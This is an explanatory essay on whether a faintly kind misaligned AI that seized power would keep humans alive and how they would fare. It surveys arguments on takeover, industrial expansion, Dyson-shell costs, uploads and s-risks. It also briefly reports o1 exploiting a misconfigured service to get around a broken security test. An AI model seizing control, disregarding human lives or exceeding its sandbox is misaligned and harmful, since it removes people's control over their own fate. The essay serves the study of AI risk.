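# Whether a slightly kind misaligned AI would keep humans alive, and how well they would live

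## What "slightly kind" means and what is in dispute

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI disagree about what would happen to people if AI systems took control of the world. Some expect that everyone would die, because the AIs would put the Earth to other uses. Others point out that an AI that commands the solar system, and later a great many other stars, could keep humanity alive with a tiny fraction of what it owns, so even a trace of concern for people might be enough. Those who expect extinction reply that the trace would be missing, or would take a form that people would not recognise as kindness. If an AI did keep people alive, their lives could be anything from pleasant to worse than death.

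### Takeover, indifference and faint kindness

A *misaligned* AI is one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, and a *takeover* happens when misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt excludes three cases from the definition of takeover: those where some human group controls the AIs, those where AIs pay or trade for their power and largely keep their side of the deal, and those where digital copies of human minds hold an appreciable part of the power.

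An *indifferent* AI gives no weight either way to whether humans or animals live or suffer. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why such an AI would be dangerous. Living things contain energy and the sun contains far more, and an AI with any large project could use both. Humanity would also have just shown that it can build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and might build a rival. Greenblatt agrees that an indifferent AI would kill everyone, probably through *industrial expansion*, in which AIs rapidly build factories, power plants and computers. This could make Earth uninhabitable as a by-product. The dispute is over AIs that give human lives some weight above zero.

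Soares calls that weight *pseudokindness*, which means giving some share of one's resources to what existing weak agents want. He avoids plain "kindness" because the word has too many other associations. *Faint kindness* is pseudokindness with a very small share, such as a millionth, a billionth or a trillionth. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, wrote in a comment on Soares's essay that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. By the same arithmetic, a billionth is about $100,000 a year and a millionth is about $100 million.

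The weight an agent puts on a goal is easy to confuse with the share of resources it spends on that goal. Suppose an AI assigns the value 1 to using everything it will ever control for its main purpose and the value *w* to keeping humans alive, which would use up a fraction *c* of those resources. If value is proportional to resources, keeping people alive loses the AI *c* in value and gains it *w*, so it does so whenever *w* is larger than *c*. Greenblatt thinks *c* is probably well under a billionth. If *w* is a billionth and *c* is a trillionth, people live, and the AI spends a trillionth of its resources on them. It has no reason to spend more unless it also values something about their lives beyond bare survival. If *w* is a trillionth and *c* is a billionth, people die even though the AI cares about them a little.

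A commenter on the Redwood Research notes worked through a toy case of this kind. The AI loses 1 point for each living human it kills, and gains 10 points for each star humans use and 1,000 for each star it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as losing eight million stars, so it would slow its expansion to avoid killing them. If it could reach eight quintillion stars, this concern for human lives would make up a trillionth of everything it wanted. But it would never give people a star, because it gets a hundred times more points from using the star itself. The commenter put the chance of an AI sparing people for such reasons at about 1%.

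Some agents may not combine all their values into a single sum. An AI might be more like a coalition of drives, each with its own share of resources. If the drive to care for people had a billionth of the weight, it would then devote a billionth of the AI's resources to them, which is far more than their survival requires. An AI could also keep people alive without caring about them, because someone else rewards it for doing so. Greenblatt includes compensation from aliens the AI later meets, and *acausal trade*, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other does.

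### The disputants

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares runs, expects a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares allow that survival is possible but call the death of everyone overwhelmingly more likely. Soares holds that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as the AI grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it. Christiano put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%, because he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would not care at all. Greenblatt guesses that, in expectation, about half of the people now living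 would die. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, asked in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) whether a runaway AI would cause more suffering than one with human-inspired goals, and left the question open.

Much of this disagreement is about what the AI gives a small weight to, more than how small the weight is. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI that has the whole of human values at a low weight from an AI that has fragments of them. The argument that kindness would take few of an AI's resources works for the AI with the whole set, because people would want what it gave them. An AI with fragments might want to preserve humans but also to edit them, much as conservation-minded people might remove agonising parasites from nature if they could.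 Even an AI that purely wanted people to get what they want would have to settle which wants to serve. It could grant the wishes people express today, or it could follow their *extrapolated volition*, which is what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Christiano thinks an AI could avoid outcomes that people would find as bad as death without anything so refined, by consulting the people it was trying to help and stopping if they objected.

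### Surviving, living well and a good future

Whether people survive, whether the survivors live well, and whether the future as a whole goes well are separate questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. For example, an AI might move all eight billion people into a *reserve*, a bounded place on Earth or elsewhere, where it feeds them, cures their diseases and otherwise leaves them alone. It uses everything else it can reach, including other galaxies, for its own projects. People would have survived, and most would live more comfortably than most people do now, but humanity would have lost nearly all of the future it might have had. If the AI also granted wishes inside the reserve, cruel ones as readily as kind ones, everyone might still be alive but many might be miserable. How well the future goes as a whole also depends on what the AI's projects contain.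 If they are machinery that feels nothing, the loss is whatever might have existed in their place, but if they contain vast numbers of suffering minds, the contentment of eight billion people would do little to make up for that suffering.

Yudkowsky and Soares separate the last two questions. In a footnote to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, they call it a tragedy on a cosmic scale for humanity to keep only a millionth or a billionth of the universe, even if the people in the "terrarium" are happy. They then set that loss aside and argue that a happy terrarium is itself unlikely. The two questions were less clearly separated in the discussion under Soares's 2023 essay. Soares said there that he had not thought much about whether humanity might get a spare asteroid or a place in an alien zoo, since it mattered little compared with the rest of the universe. A commenter replied that most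 people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so a warning of certain death has to be true in its own right. Soares doubted that people would still have those priorities after reflection.

None of them treats survival in a reserve as a reason to accept a takeover. Christiano finds the probability of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10% or 90%. Greenblatt thinks that someone who lowers their estimate of the share of people killed from 90% to 25% should probably change little about what they do. But the difference is large for someone who wants to know what would happen to the people alive today.

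### What counts as death

Estimates of how many people an AI would kill depend on what counts as death. Greenblatt's definition, in the Redwood Research notes, includes more than bodily death. He also counts a person as dead if an AI changes them without their informed consent in a way they would consider about as bad as death or worse. The same applies if the change makes them an extremely different person, with wildly different preferences. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. Those people would be physically alive and say that all was well, but he would count them all as dead.

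An *upload* is a copy of a person's mind, made from a brain scan and running on a computer. Greenblatt does not count uploading as death if the person agreed to it, even if the body is gone. If the person did not agree, he asks whether they would be fine with it on reflection, including what happens to them afterwards. The same procedure could therefore count as killing one person but not another.

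In the same notes, extinction means that every human is dead, in this wide sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. It does not count as extinction if people knowingly choose to stop existing or to turn themselves into something no longer human. It does count if every human dies and an AI later simulates new humans who have no real connection to those now living.

Other writers define these outcomes differently. Soares does not count building an improved copy of humanity as sparing it. A commenter on the same essay gave odds on mass killing but excluded cases where the AI lets everyone live out a normal lifespan and then allows human civilisation to end. Under Greenblatt's 300-year rule, those cases appear to count as extinction. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same events and report different death tolls.

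Greenblatt's definition of being alive requires that people remain recognisably themselves, but it requires nothing else about how well they live. A prisoner in constant pain, with mind and memories intact, is alive by this definition. Greenblatt notes separately that fates as bad as death or worse are possible.

### What makes a life go well

To judge how well people would live in an AI's keeping, we need some idea of what makes a life good for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* describes the three families of theories that philosophers usually distinguish. All three allow well-being to be negative. Someone in terrible agony that will never end has a life that is worse for them than no life at all.

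Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both by how long they last and how intense they are. For a hedonist, a woman in a reserve whose friends are all puppets of the AI is doing well if she enjoys their company and never finds out. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, which would give people any experience they liked, such as that of writing a great novel, without their knowing they were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in for life would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and not merely feel as if they had. Hedonists can answer that this intuition is a habit of mind that itself promotes happiness, and the encyclopedia entry cautions against dismissing hedonism because of the experience machine alone.

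Desire theorists say that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. The would-be novelist on the machine wanted to write a novel and has not. A problem for this view is that some desires seem not worth having. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which a free and endless supply then satisfies. If more satisfied desire always made a life better, everyone should start taking the drug. An AI that implanted easy cravings in people and met them all would be doing the same thing to a whole population. One repair is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, but this faces the case of an orphan monk who was raised in a monastery and chooses to stay because he has no conception of life outside. Children born in a reserve would also be choosing without knowing any other life.

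A further repair counts only the desires a person would have if fully informed. This informed-desire theory is close to extrapolated volition, but as the encyclopedia states it, satisfying a desire benefits a person only if they actually have that desire. By that theory, an AI would not benefit people by giving them something their wiser selves would want but they do not want now.

Kindness could mean benefiting people according to an *objective list* theory, which holds that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Such lists often include knowledge and friendship, and some philosophers add autonomy, which is living as one sees fit. By this standard, people lose something if an AI deceives them about their situation or makes every important decision for them, even if they are content. Critics find such lists elitist. A hybrid theory partly addresses this objection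 by counting the goods on the list only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

### The suffering-focused view and s-risks

The suffering-focused view is about moral priorities and is compatible with any of these accounts of well-being. *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) defines it as giving foremost priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering rather than discomfort. Its strictest adherents want only to minimise suffering. In milder versions, happiness has value but generally ranks lower, and other versions include duties to respect people's lives and autonomy.

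The views differ in practice when an outcome combines happiness with severe suffering. If a reserve held eight billion happy people and a thousand in torment, a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, could call the result excellent. Knutsson and Vinding hold that severe suffering makes an outcome bad overall, however many good things accompany it.

People with suffering-focused views need not prefer a quick extinction. Knutsson and Vinding point out that death can harm a person who wants to go on living, that a moral rule against killing can coexist with the duty to reduce suffering, and that the happiness a person would have had matters on some of these views. They concede that some of these views are more likely than other ethical views to imply that death is the lesser evil in particular circumstances. Keeping people alive in lasting misery would be one such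 circumstance.

An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* measures that scale against the size of the long-term future as a whole, so eight billion miserable people in a reserve would be horrific but not an s-risk. An s-risk would involve far more minds, perhaps digital ones. The suffering might be a side effect of a large project, such as detailed simulations of evolution, or a cruel or vengeful agent might inflict it deliberately. It might also arise without anyone causing it, as the suffering of wild animals does.

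According to the guide, aligning AI with human intentions is neither necessary nor sufficient for preventing s-risks. A badly misaligned AI that wants only paperclips, for example, has no reason to create human-like minds that could suffer. Tomasik worries more about a *near miss*, an AI whose goals are close to human values but partly wrong. An AI that wants to create great numbers of happy simulated people, but skimps on the detail, might fill its computers with people who are going mad. Tomasik guessed that the danger is greatest in the middle ground, where an AI's goals are close to human values but humans can no longer correct them. A slightly kind AI may be nearer to that middle ground than an indifferent one.

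## Leaving Earth its sunlight and what that would cost

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would kill everyone, and he begins with the energy stored in living things. He estimated from memory, warning that he had not checked the figure for years, that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight delivers in a day. By that estimate, the whole biosphere holds about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, which the Sun gives off in under a thousandth of a second. But an indifferent AI could use both sources, and it would gain from burning forests and bodies as long as they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. Extra energy early on would also let it launch probes sooner, and so reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

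Even if the AI never touched the biosphere, people would die if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors or took the Sun apart for fuel, because Earth would freeze. Soares thinks an AI would find it much easier to take people apart than to watch them closely enough to stop them from building a rival. Being useful to the AI would protect people only until it could build something more useful out of the same matter. Horse numbers fell sharply after cars arrived, and Soares thinks most remaining horses exist because some people like them.

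Christiano accepted that such an AI might kill people, but thought Soares should have said how much it would gain by doing so. He estimated that killing everyone would add between a trillionth and a billionth to an AI's resources. He also thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make humans harmless using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter on the essay added that giving every person several superintelligent guards would take few resources compared with feeding them. An indifferent AI would not give up even these small amounts, and an AI that gives human lives some weight would do so only if it valued those lives more than the resources.

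### A gap in the shell

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argued against a claim he had often heard from people who want AI developed as fast as possible, that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagined an AI that builds a *Dyson shell*, a layer of solar collectors surrounding the Sun, and asked what it would give up by leaving a gap for Earth's light.

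The answer follows from Earth's radius *R* and its distance from the Sun *d*. Sunlight spreads over a sphere of area 4π*d*², and Earth blocks a disc of area π*R*², so its share is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)².

With *R* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, the share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of $170 billion, then the fortune of the French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he has no reason to. Even if he spent $77 on each of many things chosen at random, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are far more things than that he could pay for.

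Some people hope that humanity could trade for its sunlight. They cite David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country gets the same food as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

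The law of comparative advantage covers only the choice between trading and not trading, but an AI that holds all the power can also take what it wants. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If Freedonians could push the Sylvanians off their land and work it themselves, they would make 75 hot dogs in the 45 hours that Sylvanians take to make 45. To keep its sunlight through trade, humanity would have to use the light to make something the AI valued more than anything it could make from that light itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could do that.

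A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* objected that war usually brings greater losses than compromise, and that AIs will develop within an existing system of law and property. This may be a good reason to expect bargaining while people can still resist, but it is a weak one after a takeover, when the AI would lose almost nothing by taking Earth's sunlight.

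Other commenters disliked the comparison with Arnault. One estimated that he had given about $100 million to charity. Another proposed a different comparison, in which Arnault seizes a firm that earns $77 a year and builds it into one that earns $170 billion a year. The founder then asks for $77 a year to live on, and most people would expect Arnault to agree. These are fair points about an owner who has some sympathy for the person asking, but Yudkowsky was writing about an AI with none. He says that in "Arnault could spend $77 if he wanted to", almost everything depends on the last four words. He also points out that an AI that did care could keep everyone alive on a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so it could be generous even in a small solar system. The sunlight argument therefore gives no evidence about whether an AI would care.

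This argument assumes that some AI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting this is that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also cited a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model was supposed to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. o1 found a misconfigured service on the machine running the test, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the answer. Yudkowsky thinks that training an AI on hard problems produces this kind of persistence. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it, because that could take the least effort.

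However, a persistent AI does not always take more than its task needs. One commenter described HexHex, a program trained only to win at the board game Hex. Once it is sure to win, it often takes longer than necessary to finish, and penalising slow wins either had no effect or made it play worse. But the sunlight argument does not depend on every AI being greedy. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt says that a fast industrial expansion would happen if even some of the AIs in power wanted one, unless the others made a deal with them or fought them.

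A gap would also take some engineering. Because the Sun is much wider than Earth, a gap in collectors close to the Sun would also have to be much wider than Earth to let through light from the Sun's whole disc. At Mercury's distance, the gap would cover about one part in 70,000 of the shell, although collectors further out could catch most of the light that passed through it and missed Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page of the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, that the gap would have to follow Earth round its orbit, while collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than Earth.

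The collectors would also give off infrared radiation. If they sent it out evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much of it as it does sunlight. By a rough calculation, doubling the heat that Earth absorbs would warm it by about 50 °C. Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse?* reports a climate model by the physicist Ian Marius Peters, in which a complete swarm of collectors near Earth's orbit warms the planet by 140 °C and a partial swarm beyond Mars warms it by about 3 °C. An AI with collectors closer to the Sun than that partial swarm would have to aim their waste heat away from Earth. All these measures look feasible, but the AI would have to take them deliberately.

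### What keeping people alive would cost

People could survive on much less sunlight than Earth receives. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so 800 gigawatts is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its output, or roughly 1/200,000 of the light that falls on Earth. This counts the energy in people's food but not the energy needed to grow it. If food takes a hundred times as much energy to grow as it contains, and people go on using the roughly 20 trillion watts that civilisation uses today, the total is about 10¹⁴ watts, or 3 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. That is still less than a thousandth of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

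A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that being nice takes far more resources than people suppose, because an AI that looks after people has to keep working out what they need and how its plans affect them. On this view, this computing would never end, and could take more resources than leaving Earth its sunlight.

Planning around people would take little of the AI's energy if they all lived in one place. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If the AI could run a mind on that little power, assigning a thousand minds to each living person would take about 4 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. Assigning a million to each would take about as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth. The objection would be much stronger if having people around complicated everything the AI did, because a millionth of all its computing, forever and in every galaxy, would be far too much for an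 AI that would give up only a billionth. But machines in a distant galaxy cannot affect people on Earth, so they would not need to take them into account. Most of the extra planning would come in the first few years, while the AI was building its industry around people.

Once an AI spreads to other stars, the energy it gives up by leaving Earth its sunlight is no longer its main loss. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies within reach at about 4 billion. If each has a hundred billion stars, the Sun is less than one part in 10²⁰ of what the AI could eventually use. Greenblatt thinks the loss from giving people an entire star after a few decades would be negligible next to the loss from the initial delay.

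He and Christiano attribute most of the AI's loss to that delay. An AI would have to hold back its industrial expansion to protect people from it, and some galaxies would become permanently unreachable in the meantime. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable enough for people to survive would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. On the faster timetable he associates with Soares and Yudkowsky, he thought the delay would be closer to hours or days.

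In the comments under the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt described how an AI could keep the delay short. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, then resume. He expects this to take less than a year and probably less than a month. Leaving Earth intact would mean doing more of the early growth in space, which he thinks would delay the AI by less than three years and probably less than one. Uploading people would take only as long as finding and scanning them.

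| Form of survival | Main cost | Share of all the resources the AIs will ever reach |
|---|---|---|
| Earth left intact | Probably under a year's delay | Probably under a billionth |
| People in shelters | Probably under a month's delay | Less than for an intact Earth |
| People as uploads | Time to find and scan everyone | Perhaps a trillionth, or less |

Greenblatt's ranking is more certain than his figures. The commenter he was replying to suspected that building from the Moon and Mercury instead of Earth would cause delays that are harder to avoid, and pointed out that even a tiny share of the reachable universe is a lot of galaxies. If a year's delay loses the AI a billionth of the reachable universe, it loses about four galaxies, and a month's delay loses it a third of one. To accept a month's delay, an AI that adds up all its values in a single sum would have to care about people more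 than about everything it could do with a third of a galaxy.

The ranking also means that a less kind AI would be limited to worse forms of survival for humans. Suppose that leaving Earth intact would take a billionth of all resources, shelters a ten-billionth, and uploads a trillionth. An AI willing to give up two billionths could choose any of them. One willing to give up half a billionth could not spare Earth, but it could boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. One willing to give up a hundredth of a billionth could only upload people, which some would regard as death.

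An AI with enough resources to shelter people would still upload them instead if a running copy of a person satisfied it as well as the living body. Greenblatt thinks an AI with any kindness might well respect people's refusal to be uploaded, partly because keeping them physically alive would take so few extra resources. He estimated that shelters would take between one and a thousand times the resources of uploads. If the true figure is near the low end, few AIs would be willing to devote resources to uploads but not to shelters.

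### When a cheap motive still fails

These estimates assume that the AI is already secure. During a takeover, killing people might make it more likely to win, and if it would give up only a billionth of its resources to keep them alive, even a small improvement in its chances would matter more to it. Christiano thinks a weak AI might carry out threats, or might be unable to make people harmless without killing them. A faint wish to keep people alive would also have little effect if the AI had a stronger wish that conflicted with it, such as turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

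Even a secure AI might be impatient. It would lose little from a month's delay only if it cared about the distant future almost as much as the present. An AI that valued things 1% less for every year it had to wait would lose nearly a thousandth of everything it wanted by waiting a month. That is about 800,000 times the billionth that a patient AI might lose by leaving Earth intact. To keep the loss below a millionth, the AI would have to discount the future by no more than about a thousandth of 1% a year. Greenblatt points out that impatience would also make a takeover less likely. A takeover takes time, so an impatient AI would get less out of it and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

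Competition could make delay risky even for patient AIs. Suppose two AIs start with the same amount of industry and each doubles it every week. If one stops for a month to move people into shelters, it ends up with about a twentieth of the other's industry. The AI that paused could lose nearly everything, even though civilisation as a whole would lose almost nothing. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. AIs that could make binding agreements could also avoid the problem by all pausing together, but at least one would have to care enough about people to propose it.

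Finally, an AI might care about people but never act on it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that most people could keep the nearest anthill supplied with sugar for almost nothing, but do not. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to show that people will not spend even a tiny amount on things they do not care about. But someone who would mildly like the ants to be fed would probably not buy the sugar either. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at pursuing very small aims unrelated to the rest of their work, because even a task that needs few resources takes some effort to set up. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this, and considers it plausible but unlikely that one would want to keep people alive and fail to act. The AI would have to act early, though, because people would need shelters before the oceans boil.

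## How people treat animals, as evidence of faint kindness

A victorious AI would lose very little by keeping people alive, so their survival may depend on whether it cares enough to accept that small loss. Nobody can observe such an AI, but people have long had power over weaker creatures, and Christiano thinks how people treat them is evidence about other intelligent minds. He argued this in a long exchange with Soares, who thinks human behaviour is much weaker evidence about AIs.

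### Christiano's argument

Christiano's argument is about pseudokindness, which is narrower than liking animals. Someone who only liked the look of cows could replace them with prettier cow-shaped objects, but Christiano thinks most people also care a little about the cows themselves. He says people kill cows because it meaningfully helps them with some other goal, and that they would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He thinks humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources to satisfying what weak creatures want, although cows would get only a small part of that.

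Christiano read Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% sure that an AI would give less than a trillionth of its resources. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and if he is right, they give over a million times that share. He finds it odd to be confident that AIs will fall so far short of the one known case, unless someone can explain what makes humans unusual.

Natural selection does little to remove very small amounts of kindness. Suppose two lineages grow equally fast, except that one gives away a trillionth of its resources each generation. After *n* generations, that lineage has (1 − 10⁻¹²)ⁿ times the resources of the other, so it would take about 700 billion generations to fall to half as much. Whether a mind has a trace of kindness therefore depends mostly on quirks of how it formed.

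Christiano adds that a mind with messy, varied preferences has more chances to have a kind preference. If a mind had 1,000 independent preferences, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kind, the chance that at least one was kind would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If all 1,000 came from a single source and were kind or unkind together, the chance would be only 1 in 1,000. Variety also helps little if kind preferences are extremely rare. If each of the 1,000 independent preferences had a one-in-a-billion chance of being kind, the chance of any kindness would be only about one in a million.

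A commenter on the exchange thought that competition could still gradually eliminate AIs' kindness. If AIs build new AIs and fight over resources, the ones best at seizing resources and copying themselves will multiply until the survivors learn to coordinate. Greenblatt replied that an AI that mostly wants long-run power can do whatever gaining power requires and be kind afterwards, so competition need not remove its kindness. He accepted that an all-out race could still make a faintly kind AI unwilling to spend the resources on shelters, but was fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate first.

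Another commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness would not also have a trillionth of less pleasant human traits, such as enjoying the suffering of its enemies. Christiano answered that training gives an AI far less reason to become spiteful than evolution gave humans, because spite would gain it nothing. That is a good reason to doubt that an AI would be very spiteful, but a weaker reason to rule out a trace of spite, since he argues that a trace of kindness can arise without selection favouring it.

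### Reasoning from a single species

One objection is that Christiano asks about kindness because humans happen to be kind, like a marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target round the hole. Any evolved species could look at its own quirks and wrongly conclude that most minds share them. Christiano agrees that this would be a mistake in the case of art, since people only ask whether AIs will like art because they like it themselves. But he argues that any species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, would want to know whether the AI would spare it, so people's kindness is not why they ask.

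Another objection is that kindness is a by-product of how humans evolved. In an older essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky suggested that sympathy may have arisen because ancestral brains already mirrored what others felt, which made it easy to evolve care for relatives and later for allies who traded favours. Kindness to animals would then be a misfiring of feelings that evolved for kin and friends, which an AI without kin or friends would lack.

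Christiano replied that AIs also go through selection. Developers reward them for doing things people like and for seeming kind, and this could misfire in much the same way. He also thinks humans had stronger incentives to be unkind than AIs have in training. Simple confusion can't explain human kindness, because people can easily tell relatives from strangers and the strong from the weak, and they still care a little about strangers and weak creatures.

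Even a single case can be strong evidence. Suppose someone is 99% sure that only one kind of mind in 1,000 has any kindness, and gives a 1% chance to the view that half of them do. Learning that the only known intelligent species is kind should multiply the odds of the second view by 500, from 99 to 1 against to about 5 to 1 in favour. Christiano thinks the arguments that kindness should be rare are mostly guesses about which minds are likely, and that one real observation should count for at least as much.

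Human kindness would not change the mind of someone who already expected most evolved species to be kind and most AIs not to be. Yudkowsky holds roughly this view. Christiano summarised it as a 5% chance of kindness for aliens and about 0% for AIs. Yudkowsky reportedly said later that he expects something like kindness to be fairly common among evolved creatures. Human kindness is evidence about AIs only to the extent that training resembles evolution in the ways that led to kindness.

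In Soares's paraphrase of Christiano's position, people have seen kindness once, so they might start with a 50% chance of seeing it again. They might argue this down to 10% by pointing to peculiarities of human history, but not to 0.1%. Soares thought this reasoning might hold for an AI that granted people's wishes within some budget. He was much more doubtful about an AI that did right by people in a way they would find reasonable, because he thought far fewer kinds of mind would do that.

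### The accidents behind human niceness

In 2022, Soares answered people who hoped that AIs would learn to care about others by growing up among them. They pointed out that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, because people are good at spotting partners who only pretend to care, and those partners do worse. They thought an AI rewarded for playing nicely might come to care in the same way.

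Soares replied that kindness was only one way to form alliances. It presumably helped people's ancestors to do so, and therefore to have more children, but a species could also rely on a reputation for honesty, on minds that others can easily read, or on merging completely with a new ally. Even a species that adopted some of its allies' goals might adopt more or fewer of them than humans do, lose patience sooner, or ignore kinds of cheating that humans find outrageous. Power might also corrupt an alien mind differently from how it corrupts people, in a way nobody knew to guard against.

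He also thinks empathy may depend on how human brains happen to work. People probably imagine others' feelings with the same machinery that produces their own, which would explain why picturing someone else's pain can hurt. If an AI represented people differently from how it represented itself, it could predict exactly when a person would scream without feeling anything like distress itself.

Even an AI that started out kind might change when it examined its own values. In one of Soares's examples, an AI is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. When the AI notices the inconsistency, it could extend its kindness to people it cannot see, or it could drop the kindness. Small differences in how a mind settles such conflicts could lead to very different behaviour. Soares compares this to a person who loves sneering at opponents but has a slight doubt about it. The doubt may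 win in the end, even though the pleasure is much stronger.

Yudkowsky made a similar case with a list of about ten things that made humans kind. For example, people needed to trade favours but were not clever enough to keep exact track of them, and they lived mostly among allies. Christiano thought the list supported the opposite conclusion. If each item adds some kindness by itself, there are many ways to become kind, and other minds will have their own causes of kindness. A sum of many independent causes also varies less from mind to mind. With ten causes of similar size, the variation relative to the average is about a third of what it would be with one.

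Whether a long list of causes makes kindness common or rare depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten, each independently present in half of all minds. If any one of them is enough, 1,023 minds in 1,024 have some kindness, but if all ten are necessary, only 1 in 1,024 does. Christiano's reading seems better for a trace of concern about weak creatures. Soares's is more plausible for kindness that people would welcome, because several things would have to turn out right together, and help of the wrong kind could be as bad as death.

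If Anyone Builds It also challenges the idea that an AI would pick up a little of everything. The book that the supplement accompanies includes a parable about aliens who care how many stones are in their nests, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that at least one reader will bring forty-one stones indoors just to show how varied human values are. They think this readiness to care about almost any idea is probably a human quirk, perhaps caused by peer pressure and a tribal past. An AI without this quirk could read about kindness millions of times and never come to value it.

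Christiano partly accepts one opposing argument. Evolution shaped people's feelings while they were still unintelligent. If it had kept optimising them long after they could work out when kindness benefited them, it might have removed the kindness that didn't. Developers, however, keep training AIs as they become more intelligent. Christiano thinks this matters only if kindness is a disadvantage during training. An AI that loses nothing by being kind could stay kind, but he agrees that one trained for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious liability would eventually lose its kindness.

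Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expects kindness to fail to protect humans for a different reason. People once cared about what gods and spirits wanted. Those who stopped caring did not feel they had become harsher, because they no longer thought the idea of a god described anything real. A superintelligence might come to see "existing weak creatures and their preferences" as a similarly confused idea. Another commenter imagined three-year-olds building an AI and debating whether it would be kind to stuffed animals.

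A superintelligence would know that people exist and want to live, which weakens both comparisons. Adults know that toys feel nothing, and most people who stopped serving gods had concluded that there were none. Christiano does not believe that humans would discard 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they thought about it long enough. Greenblatt likewise finds it implausible that most people, on reflection, would kill others who wanted to live. This is evidence about human values, though, and an AI might start its reflection from different values.

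### What people spend on nature

Soares also doubts that people are kind in Christiano's sense at all. He might pay $5 for all fish to get what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. Someone willing to spend a tiny amount on the fish as they are may still spend nothing on them if the same money could buy something that person likes better.

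Spending figures can test part of Christiano's premise. *State of Finance for Nature 2026*, a report by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), puts 2023 spending on what UNEP calls nature-based solutions, such as protecting and restoring ecosystems, at $220 billion. UNEP equates $571 billion with 0.5% of world output, so $220 billion is about 0.2%, or nearly 2,000 millionths.

People spend much of this money for reasons other than kindness to animals. They restore wetlands to protect towns from floods, for example, and the $23 billion from private sources includes carbon offsets and certified commodities as well as philanthropy. But people would still meet the threshold of a millionth if they spent even one dollar in 1,700 of this money for the animals' own sake.

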